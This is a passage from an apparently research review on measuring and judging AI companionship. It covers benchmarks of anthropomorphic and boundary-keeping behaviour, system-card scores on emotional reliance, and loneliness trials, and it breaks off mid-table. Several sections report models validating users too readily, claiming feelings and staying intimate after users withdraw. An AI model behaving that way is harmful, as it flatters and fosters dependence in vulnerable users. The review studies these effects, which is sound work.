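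All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested in 2025 reinforced companionship more than they kept boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. When a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them, Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Phi-4 replied that it was glad the user felt supported and mentioned professional counsellors.

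Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users described a relationship with it. But with users who were lonely, grieving or otherwise vulnerable, it and Gemma-3 kept the fewest boundaries. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. This describes Claude better than OpenAI's o3-mini, which kept comparatively many boundaries with vulnerable users. All these results depend on a single judge. Longer replies were also more likely to show any of the traits, so a model that writes long replies can score highly on opposing traits.

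A single reply also can't show what happens later in a conversation. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, therefore let each conversation run for five turns. Their test, AnthroBench, covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claiming to be a person, claiming to have a body, expressing internal states such as emotions, and building a relationship with the user. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro plays a user who wants friendship, life coaching, career advice or help with planning. Each of the 960 conversations opens with a message designed to draw out a human-like answer, for example by asking what the AI most enjoyed as a child. Three other models judge the replies, and a behaviour counts as present if two of them find it. (A program simply counts first-person pronouns.)

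The four models tested, all from 2024, behaved much alike. Most of the human-like behaviours counted were relationship-building, such as validating the user's feelings, and these were most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. To validate the counts, the researchers had 1,101 people talk to an AI that showed either many or few human-like behaviours. People found the AI more human-like when it showed many.

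For most of the behaviours, more than half of first appearances came after the first turn. This is a good reason to test more than one reply, but it doesn't show that models become more human-like as a conversation goes on. Suppose a model has a constant 10 percent chance of claiming a feeling in each reply. In about 76 percent of the five-turn conversations where it makes such a claim, the first one will come after the first turn.

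### Testing for good companionship

In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) treat companionship as a skill. They had 28 models talk for 20 turns with each of 500 simulated people, in both Chinese and English. Judge models scored the models from 1 to 10 on ten abilities, including understanding emotions, responding well to good news, tolerating uncertainty without rushing to a solution, and challenging the user when that would help.

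Each simulated person has things to reveal at three depths, called surface, mid and core. A hidden rule, the disclosure gate, lets the person go deeper once the model has shown real understanding, and makes them withdraw if the model judges, lectures or hurries them. One of these people is getting married and fears losing control of her life. She withdraws if the model says that her fear is normal and the couple will be very happy, but reveals more if it says that marriage must seem to her like giving up her say in her own life.

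Liu and colleagues find that models most often fail by offering warmth in place of real support. Three models made for role-play ranked near the bottom. No model got users to the core level on average, but the researchers had deliberately made that level hard to reach, so this result is weak evidence of how soon a real person would confide in a model.

The judges in the tests above are mostly language models, but in *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), people rated the simulated conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both sides of 2,240 conversations, each four, six or eight messages long. The researchers told it to give the chatbot one of 16 behaviours in one of seven uses, such as answering a factual question or responding to someone's emotions. Thirteen behaviours were companionable, such as claiming emotions or calling the user "my darling". Two worked against companionship,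 by dismissing the user's feelings or stating that the chatbot was an AI. The last was a control with no special behaviour.

Readers rated the chatbot in two studies, one with 628 Americans and one with 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. In both, companionship behaviours made readers like the chatbot slightly less and trust it less as a source of information. Readers in the larger study also saw it as less human-like. Claims of a relationship with the user lowered ratings the most. However, readers in the American study also gave lower ratings when the chatbot dismissed the user's feelings or said that it was an AI, so they didn't simply prefer a more distant chatbot.

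These findings seem to conflict with the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people liked a relationship-seeking AI more than a relationship-avoiding one. But Kirk's participants talked to the AI themselves, whereas Anthis and colleagues asked people to read a stranger's conversation, in which "my darling" could appear within a few messages with no history to explain it. Their results are good evidence of how such behaviour looks to an observer, but much weaker evidence of how it feels to the user.

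### Why warmth can raise one score and lower another

The four tests differ in what they count as a good result:

| Test | What the judges see | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| INTIMA | One reply to an emotional message | Keeping boundaries without withholding support |
| AnthroBench | Five turns with a simulated user | No target, since it measures how often behaviours occur |
| CompanionBench | Twenty turns with a simulated user | Support that leads the user to confide |
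| CompanionSim | A short conversation between a simulated user and chatbot | No target, since it measures readers' impressions |

Suppose the jasmine user writes that she shouted at her sister at the funeral and is too ashamed to ring her. The assistant replies that her shame is understandable, that it is glad she could say so, and that it wonders what she would want her sister to know. CompanionBench's judges would probably give credit for validating her feelings and making it easier for her to go on. INTIMA's judge might mark "glad" as sounding human and the question as an attempt to keep her talking. AnthroBench's judges would record the validation and the claim of feeling without treating either as a fault. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some of the behaviours they measure are fairly harmless, such as saying "I", while expressions of attachment may encourage dependence.

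Liu and colleagues deduct points for empty encouragement and for promising too much, which lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.780 to 0.548 out of 1. But they count it as a success when a user reveals more private things because the model has earned her trust. A user may want that from a companion, but if she had consulted an assistant about drying flowers, an evaluator might record the same change as escalation.

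A low warmth score can also mislead. A model could score very well on INTIMA's boundary traits by referring every unhappy user to a professional, but Kaffee and colleagues say emotional support matters too. An evaluator therefore has to decide what role the system should have before choosing a test, and should report the separate traits as well as any total.

### What the providers report

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test of emotional reliance that the company created in October 2025. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes with the model. In the test, a language model checks whether replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its basic pre-release safety testing.

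The most informative published scores are in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which compares new voice models with the ones they replaced. Higher scores mean safer replies:

| Source of the prompts | Old model | GPT-Live-1 | Old mini model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Written to test the policies | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The new models do far better on the artificial prompts but no better on the prompts from real users. The larger one may even be slightly worse on the real prompts, though its fall from 0.88 to 0.82 was not statistically significant. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include persistent attempts to steer the model. Good results on clear, constructed cases may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

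The lack of improvement is more notable because of how OpenAI chose the real prompts. It built the set around cases that its older voice models had handled imperfectly, so a new model that made as many mistakes overall, but different ones, should have done better on it.

Two system cards from September 2026 give less reason for concern but also less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all the safety evaluations, and improved on emotional reliance with users under 18. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on user wellbeing as broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI warns that its tests use difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

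These policy tests can also miss escalation in small steps, so an evaluator needs to know how the model's replies depend on what came before.

### Changing the history and keeping the message

*Beyond Small Talk* presents Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation (TraDE), a test that isolates the effect of conversation history. A language model plays the user, and the tested model replies to each message. The user's messages follow a preset sequence of depths, on a scale from D1 for public facts to D4 for emotional vulnerability. Different sequences end with the same message, called a probe.

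They made two comparisons. In one, the user either goes gradually from D1 to D4 or stays at D4 throughout. In the other, she either goes from D4 down to D1 or stays at D1 throughout. The two histories in each comparison end at the same depth, so the depth of the user's last message before the probe can't explain consistent differences in replies to the same probe.

Each simulated user pairs one of six topics, such as career or family, with one of seven vulnerabilities, such as fear of abandonment or a sense of being defective, for a total of 42 personas. Each persona had three conversations per trajectory with each tested model. Averaging the three reduces the influence of chance, since a language model can answer the same message differently each time.

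The researchers tested four models: Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol. They scored the replies on 26 measures taken from INTIMA, AnthroBench and ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating users too readily and accepting their view of a situation without question. With probes at four depths, the number of comparisons was:

2 pairs of histories × 4 probe depths × 4 models × 26 measures = 832

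History made a significant difference in 119 of the comparisons, or 14.3 percent. The statistical correction is meant to keep false positives to about 5 percent of the significant results, so perhaps six of the 119 are due to chance. The effect also appeared when the probe was shallow, with 14.9 percent of comparisons significant at D1.

The clearest effect was on framing, meaning whether the model accepts or questions the user's account. Framing differed in 18 of 32 comparisons. In one example, a user told Qwen3-32B about concentrating on work and climbing. After a history that had deepened gradually, the model called this a "smart and protective way to manage your energy". After a history that had been deep throughout, it called the same activities a "shield" against what the user was really feeling.

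I would not assume either reply is better. A good friend might notice that someone was using work to avoid a painful subject, but might also be wrong. TraDE shows that the reply depends on the history, but someone still has to judge whether the change helps the user.

The history also contains the model's own replies, which could influence what it says next. After many emotional messages, the model may keep offering comfort because its earlier replies did, rather than because of anything the user revealed. To separate these effects, researchers could keep the user's messages but replace the model's earlier replies with neutral ones.

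### What in the history makes the difference?

The researchers next changed individual features of the history to see which of them mattered:

| Difference between the histories | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|
| Depth and the time spent at deeper levels, changed together | 85 of 416 (20.4%) |
| Deepest level reached | 5 of 416 in one test, 8 of 416 in another |
| When the deepest disclosure came | 8 of 375 |
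| Order of the disclosures | 5 of 416 in one test, 1 of 416 in another |
| Average depth, with the deepest level and its position unchanged | 10 of 1,248 (0.8%) |

They conclude that accumulated exposure to deeper disclosures matters more than any single confession. If so, an evaluator who looks only for the moment a user first reveals a secret may miss much of what changes the model's behaviour.

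But the table doesn't show why exposure matters. Changing the average depth alone had almost no effect, while changing depth and duration together had a much larger one. The larger effect could be due to the number of deep turns, the combination of depth and duration, or some deep disclosures coming closer to the probe. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate depth, duration and recency.

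They also tested how long the effect lasts. One group of simulated users went from D1 to D4 and then sent four D1 messages, while another stayed at D1 throughout. By the end of the deep part, the two histories had produced significant differences on 38 combinations of a model and a measure. Thirty of the 38 were still detectable after the four shallow messages. The researchers calculated how much of each difference remained:

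share remaining = difference at a later turn / difference at turn 7

The deep part ended at turn 7. After four shallow turns, the median difference was 58 percent of its size at turn 7. If it kept shrinking at that rate, about a third would be left after eight shallow turns (0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34). This is a rough projection, and the 58 percent may be too low. It comes from the 38 differences that stood out at turn 7, some of which probably looked larger than they were by chance. Those would tend to shrink when measured again, even if the underlying effect had not faded.

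One conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a personal disclosure can still affect the model's advice several turns later. The user mentioned having panic attacks while working on a project, then spent several turns on schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user then needed to find the project's instructions, the model advised stopping and asking a trusted adult for help if the search "starts another panic attack". It gave only scheduling advice to a user who had never mentioned panic.

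Some people would be grateful for that reminder, but others would feel they could no longer ask about a document without hearing about their panic attacks. Guo and colleagues' interviewees made both kinds of complaint about their companions' memory.

### When the user steps back

To find out whether people adapt in the same way, the researchers used ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations between people. They graded the depth of each help-seeker's messages and looked for conversations that followed a similar path to TraDE's. People may take different numbers of turns to open up, so the researchers compared the paths using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of one sequence to align it with another without changing the order. They then scored the human supporters' replies on the same measures and compared them with those of eight models.

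All eight models showed more empathy, validation and agreement than the supporters. They also did more to keep the conversation going. More relevant to escalation is how these behaviours rose and fell over a conversation. This table shows how many of the eight models differed significantly from the supporters in that respect:

| Behaviour | User goes deeper | User steps back | User goes deeper, then steps back |
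|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user's framing | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Agreeing too readily | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Validation (ELEPHANT's measure) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Validation (AnthroBench's measure) | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Empathy | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Sounding human | 8 | 6 | 7 |

On the first three measures, the models differed from people mainly when users stepped back. The other measures don't show this pattern, and the two measures of validation gave opposite results. The finding therefore applies to particular behaviours and ways of scoring them, not to warmth in general.

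In one human conversation, a supporter reassured someone who was anxious about failing a test. When the person moved on to the result, the supporter asked, "What was your score?" and offered reassurance again only after the person became self-critical. GPT-4.1, by contrast, reassured a user who had returned to practical matters. Early in the conversation, it answered a remark about keeping down the cost of a loft with brisk encouragement. After the user had confided something painful and gone back to the budget, it told them not to lose heart.

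The same problem occurs in session 7 of the worked example, where the user returns to talking about jasmine while the system stays as intimate as before. TraDE gives evaluators a controlled way to test for this. But the researchers fix the user's depth in advance, so nothing the model says can make her open up or withdraw. TraDE can therefore show that a model stays too intimate when its user pulls back, but not that it led her to open up.

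### How far can simulated users and judges be trusted?

Simulated users can write convincing messages, but that doesn't show they can predict what a particular person would say after forty sessions. In 290 conversations from AnthroBench, people rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the tested AI 3.47. Readers in CompanionSim's American study found simulated conversations more natural than real ones, though many of the real ones were Replika conversations that users had posted online, which may be odder than most.

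CompanionBench's simulator learned partly from hundreds of thousands of messages by real users, but only 2.28 percent of turns in the real conversations showed someone making a deep disclosure that the AI had earned. Liu and colleagues therefore added artificial conversations in which users opened up to a good AI or withdrew from a poor one. As a result, the simulator learned when to open up or withdraw largely from examples the researchers had designed. If its simulated users confide more after an empathetic reply, the simulator is working as intended, but this is not independent evidence that people do the same.

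Better data from providers would improve simulated tests. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, published a test of how 77 model variants respond to users in a mental health crisis. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations and made them more realistic with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for support. Transluce also studied how the programming interfaces that most evaluators test differ from the apps that most people use. This difference matters for research on intimacy because memory may exist only in the app.

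Liu and colleagues found that judge models favoured models from their own company by about 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. TraDE's three judges, Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B, were also among the models it tested. A constant bias matters little when the researchers compare a model with itself after two different histories, since it would affect both scores equally. Bias is a bigger problem in the comparison with people, because a judge could favour the style of its own replies over that of the supporters' replies.

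Another weakness of the human comparison is that the supporters talked to real people, while the models talked to simulated users whose messages were limited to two sentences. Some of the differences may come from the users rather than from who was replying. The supporters were also there to give emotional support, so matching them perfectly wouldn't show that an assistant had behaved well during a task such as helping someone dry flowers. People who know each other well might be a better reference for long relationships, and professionals who have to keep some distance might be a better one for an assistant.

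### What a test over many sessions would need

All of TraDE's histories fit within one conversation, and the tested models had no stored memory. Persistent memory could weaken or strengthen the effects. A memory summary might omit the panic attacks, or it might place "has panic attacks" at the start of every new session. In the second case, the disclosure would never recede as it does during a single conversation, and the effect might not fade.

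A test over many sessions would therefore have to include both the model and its memory software. The researchers could give the same simulated users an assistant with normal memory, one with no memory, and one that remembers practical facts but not emotional disclosures. If only the assistant with normal memory stayed intimate after the user became less so, the stored disclosures would be the likely cause.

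Researchers would also have to separate the effects of depth, duration and recency. One design would vary whether the history is deep or shallow, whether it lasts five or twenty sessions, and whether the probe comes one day or thirty days later. This makes eight kinds of history, or 24 conditions with the three kinds of memory. With TraDE's 42 personas and three runs of each, that comes to 3,024 simulated relationships per model, or 37,800 sessions at an average of 12.5 per relationship. Transluce's 50,000 conversations suggest that a well-funded evaluator could do this.

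Probes need more care than in a single conversation because an assistant with memory may store them, which could affect later sessions. To avoid this, the researchers could copy the memory before each probe, run the probe with the copy, and continue the relationship from the original. They should also keep the model version fixed, because an update partway through could be mistaken for a change in the relationship.

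Some simulated users should follow a fixed trajectory, as in TraDE, so that the researchers can measure how the model responds to history. Others should be free to confide, change the subject, object or leave, so that the model's behaviour can affect them. The researchers would need to compare this second group's choices with those of real people over similar periods. Min and colleagues' simulations already span many sessions, but they draw on the chat histories of very few people.

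People could also help settle whether a reply that refers to an old disclosure is caring or intrusive. The researchers could show real users two replies to the same shallow message, one shaped by earlier disclosures and one not, and ask which they would want. The best people to ask are those who have made similar disclosures, since CompanionSim shows that a conversation can look quite different to readers who weren't in it.

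## Does growing intimacy with an AI harm or help people?

To learn whether growing close to an AI is good for people, researchers have to relate intimacy scores, however accurate, to outcomes that matter in their own right, such as loneliness, life satisfaction or time with friends. In surveys, people who use chatbots for companionship tend to be worse off than other users. Experiments have produced relief lasting minutes or days, several null results and, in the largest trial, a rise in loneliness over a month.

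### Confiding more and feeling worse

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Participants rated how comfortable they were confiding in chatbots and answered six questions about their wellbeing. The researchers identified companionship in three ways, one of which used chat histories that 237 participants donated. In this table, a negative number means lower wellbeing, and an asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

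| Sign of companionship | Link with wellbeing | Change in that link per standard deviation of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The user names it as their main use | −0.48 | −0.38 |
| The user describes the chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | −0.32 | −0.11* |
| Share of donated chats that involve companionship | −0.27 | Not estimated |

The main finding about disclosure is in the top row. Among people who used chatbots mainly for other things, those who disclosed more had slightly higher wellbeing (0.08 per standard deviation). Among people who came mainly for companionship, those who disclosed more had lower wellbeing (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). But only 11.8 percent of participants, about 133 people, named companionship as their main use. A much larger group, 51 percent, described their chatbot in terms of companionship, and the result for disclosure in that group was weak.

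By contrast, people in the same survey who scored higher on the researchers' scale of chatbot intensity reported higher wellbeing (0.27). That scale covers emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent and daily habits. Whether "more intimate" users look worse off therefore depends on which questions count as measuring intimacy.

In their June 2025 abstract, Zhang and colleagues also reported that the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among people without strong human support. In the revised paper, however, the size of a user's social network made no detectable difference to the link (p = .51), and a further test indicated that any true difference was too small to matter by the researchers' own standard.

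Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small networks, but the study's coefficients suggest the opposite. More intense use went with higher wellbeing for someone with an average-sized network (a coefficient of 0.25), and the association was stronger for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller (about 0.36). People with few confidants had lower wellbeing overall, but the heavy chatbot users among them were not the worst off.

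### Who confides in a chatbot, and when?

Selection could produce much of this pattern. If people with few friends are unhappier and more likely to seek a companion, companion users will be unhappier even if the companion has no effect on them. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people with smaller networks were more likely to name companionship as their main use, and more willing to confide. Three of the six wellbeing questions concerned loneliness, social support and belonging, so people with few friends would have scored low before they started using the app.

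Reverse causation is a related problem, in which low wellbeing leads to disclosure rather than disclosure lowering wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues found that 60.8 percent of high-disclosure conversations involved emotional distress and 18 percent involved suicidal thoughts. Low-disclosure conversations were more often about philosophy or work stress. People can make the deepest kind of disclosure only if they have something painful to tell. The jasmine user's confession about shouting at her sister scores D4 because something had gone badly wrong at the funeral, so a depth score partly reflects whether bad things have happened to the person.

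People with similar scores can also be doing very differently. *Chatbot Companionship*, a 2024 survey of companion users, found equally high levels of problematic use in two of its user groups, "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users". Session length had no significant direct link with loneliness. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026), a survey of 277 companion users, found that attachment style and age shaped how loneliness related to intimacy, which is another reason not to expect the same score to mean the same thing for everyone.

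Surveying the same people over time helps show whether loneliness precedes chatbot use or follows it. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered all four times. In each survey, 26 to 30 percent had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

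People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Isolation and chatbot use may therefore reinforce each other, but the link from chatbot use to later isolation is based on a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection.

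Chatbots may make people feel isolated without changing their relationships much. The broader measure is also more stable, which leaves less change to predict. Or the result for the single question may be a fluke, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The panel data also can't rule out a slow change that the researchers didn't track. For example, someone whose depression is getting worse might first turn to a chatbot and later lose touch with friends.

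Other studies have reported similar findings, though. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use to greater loneliness, and loneliness to greater chatbot use. *Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026) used a quasi-experiment, a method for estimating effects when researchers can't assign people at random. It linked companion use to more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also to more expression of grief. Someone who starts writing about her grief may be getting worse or may finally be able to talk about it, so a higher count of such words doesn't necessarily indicate harm.

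### What randomised trials have found

Random assignment rules out selection and reverse causation. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants completed an 18-item questionnaire on social health and a 20-item loneliness scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Talking to Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or loneliness.

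With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The trial makes a large effect of three weeks with Replika unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one in either direction.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social contact tended to see Replika as more human-like, and that people who saw it that way reported that it had more impact on their relationships with other people. They call this a possible cause for concern. But participants rated the impact from harmful to helpful, and the researchers' main measure was only how far each rating was from neutral, so a user whose marriage had improved could score the same as one whose marriage had suffered. The link is also only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people to see Replika as more or less human-like.

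OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial with ChatGPT, following 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so selection could explain the difference.

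A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025), does list significant differences between conditions. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, and voice was associated with better outcomes than text. But these differences appeared after the researchers controlled for how long participants used the chatbot, which participants decided after they were randomly assigned. If personal conversations put off everyone except the loneliest people, comparing participants who chatted for equally long would mean comparing lonely people in one group with a more ordinary mix in another. Personal conversation would then appear to cause loneliness even if it didn't. The unadjusted null result is therefore safer to rely on.

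Phang and colleagues also report that participants as a whole ended the month less lonely and socialising less. The trial had no group that went without the chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. In the month-long steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, a relationship-seeking manner had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Everyone in that trial also talked to an AI, so it can't show whether talking to one had an effect.

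The strongest evidence of harm comes from a French study, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of the adults in the study to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. According to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the study had 12,365 participants, and the first group nevertheless rated their AI conversations as pleasant.

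This need not contradict the smaller trials. The researchers planned to recruit enough people to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, according to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). Guingrich and Graziano would almost certainly have missed an effect that small. Most people would hardly notice it, but it could still matter across the hundreds of millions who use these systems.

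It is less clear that the AI was the cause. The control group had no daily task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of dwelling on personal problems every day, which might lower people's mood even if they wrote in a notebook instead. Fréget himself suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations might prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants' reports of how often they had them. They also assigned people to talk to an AI but didn't control how close they became to it, so the trial can't show whether the people who grew most attached were the ones who became lonelier.

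### The case for relief

The best evidence of benefit concerns how people feel soon after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes several experiments on this. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness significantly, about as much as talking to another person did. A helpful chatbot without the empathy had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none, so the novelty of typing to a machine doesn't easily explain the benefit. People who talked to the empathetic version every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

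Talking to an assistant may relieve loneliness for an evening without making the month less lonely. A user might feel better each evening after talking to her assistant, but turn down a friend's invitation because her evenings no longer feel empty. Questions asked right after a conversation would capture the relief, while questions about the past month would also capture the effect of turning down the invitation.

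A two-week experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia found a similar split. Students texted a highly supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or kept a journal. The chatbot reduced negative mood, but only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy when texting a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it.

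If so, people who grow more intimate with an AI could feel increasingly understood without becoming less lonely, and a scale based on feeling understood would not detect this. But the experiment also gave the students in one group a willing person to text every day, which many lonely people lack. Someone who is housebound often has nobody to talk to instead of a chatbot. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The programme had no comparison group, so some of that improvement could have happened anyway, especially if people joined when they were unusually lonely.

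A fair assessment should count better mood as a benefit even when loneliness doesn't change, rather than treat it only as something that draws people into dependence.

### When the companion changes overnight

Some harm may come only when the relationship is interrupted. Boles describes research by De Freitas and colleagues on two such interruptions. In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder. The researchers compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update, analysing 54,861 posts in forums about the two products.

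The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this loss, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These are percentages of posts, not of users, and unhappy customers have more reason to post after an unwelcome change. The posts also contain no clinical assessment, and De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users may use the app unusually heavily and have fewer friends offline. Still, the timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the surge. Unlike most surveys of companion users, this study could examine a change that happened on a known date and came from outside the users' own circumstances.

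The larger surge among Replika users would fit with closer relationships hurting more to lose, but the two updates also differed. Replika removed a feature that some people had paid for, while OpenAI changed a general tone and had announced the change in advance. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that users' reactions to losing a companion depended on whom they held responsible, how final the loss seemed and how human they considered the companion. Two people with the same closeness score could therefore react very differently to the same update.

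Grief of this kind also suggests that intimacy itself may not be the harm. "Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se," De Freitas told Boles. He thinks it can give people security and make them more resilient, but that it also leaves them vulnerable to the company's later decisions. On this view, a provider could reduce the damage without making users less close to the AI, for example by giving notice and letting them keep the old version for a while. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that no platform had deliberately designed how such relationships end.

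### Attachment, addiction or neither?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. A 2026 review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found no proof of either true attachment or a distinct addiction. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises De Freitas's opposing argument that attachment theory already explains how people bond with AI companions and that no new framework is needed.

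De Freitas and the review may be closer than they seem. De Freitas proposes which theory fits, while the review examines whether anyone has shown that the bonds meet its criteria. A theory can be right before there is adequate evidence for it. To show attachment in the clinical sense, researchers would have to observe people seeking out the AI when distressed, being calmed by it and suffering when separated from it. A questionnaire completed at an ordinary moment can't show that.

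The case that AI chatbots can be addictive rests heavily on people's own accounts. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes an analysis of 334 posts and comments from 14 online discussion boards. Many users wrote that a chatbot dominated their thoughts or that they had tried to quit and failed, which are established criteria for behavioural addiction. The researchers connected this to how easily a chatbot grants any request, and UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* suggests that design is partly to blame. The posts are good evidence that some people feel they have lost control, but they can't show how many, because the researchers looked for posts on that subject.

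Distress after an update doesn't show whether users were addicted to a chatbot, because withdrawal and grief look much alike from outside. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens users' reactions to the loss of Replika's erotic roleplay to withdrawal, while adding that no clinical diagnosis exists. But people grieving a spouse also long for them, think about them constantly and sleep badly. Failed attempts to cut down before the loss would be better evidence of addiction.

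Some questionnaires on "AI dependence" add to the confusion by mixing emotional dependence with reliance on the chatbot as a tool, as *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out.

Whether people are labeled attached or addicted is a limited guide to whether an AI helps or harms them. If De Freitas is right, an attachment can do someone good. A month of pleasant conversations can also make people slightly lonelier without anyone becoming addicted, if the French result holds up.

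### Is any level of intimacy harmful?

No intimacy scale has a published score above which closeness to an AI becomes harmful. To find one, researchers would have to measure intimacy first and harm later, in people whose lives were otherwise similar, and check whether harm became more common above a certain score. Zhang and colleagues measured everything at the same time and fitted straight lines, which would not reveal such a threshold. Folk and Dunn measured social use over time, but use is not the same as closeness.

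A cutoff chosen without such evidence would mostly identify a type of relationship. People who see an AI as a friend, partner or relative score near the top of the bonding inventory by Chen, Xue and colleagues, so setting the limit at 4 out of 5 would in effect define those relationships as harmful. It would also treat the jasmine user the same whether she tells the assistant about the quarrel and then finds the courage to ring her sister, or finds that telling the assistant is enough and never rings.

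Even a fairly accurate cutoff score would produce many false alarms if serious harm is uncommon. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users come to harm, and the cutoff flags 40 of them but also a fifth of the other 950. It would flag 230 people, 190 of whom would not come to harm. A provider might reasonably use such a cutoff to decide which users to check in with, but not to take away anyone's companion.

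Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are looking for earlier and more specific warning signs by examining court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and users (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). As of November 2026, they were still trying to determine when to intervene. The court documents may show what tends to happen before serious harm, but they cover only cases that led to lawsuits, so the team will also need to find out how often the same signs appear in relationships that end well.

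## Which long-term studies are missing, and how would they be built?

To find out whether an assistant pushes its users towards intimacy, researchers would need to vary its behaviour at random, for months, in a product that people had chosen for themselves. No published study seems to do all of this. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, but had no influence over the chatbots. This table compares their design with five others:

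| Design | Length | People | Control over the system | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with new Replika users | 12 weeks | 25 | None | Users' accounts only |
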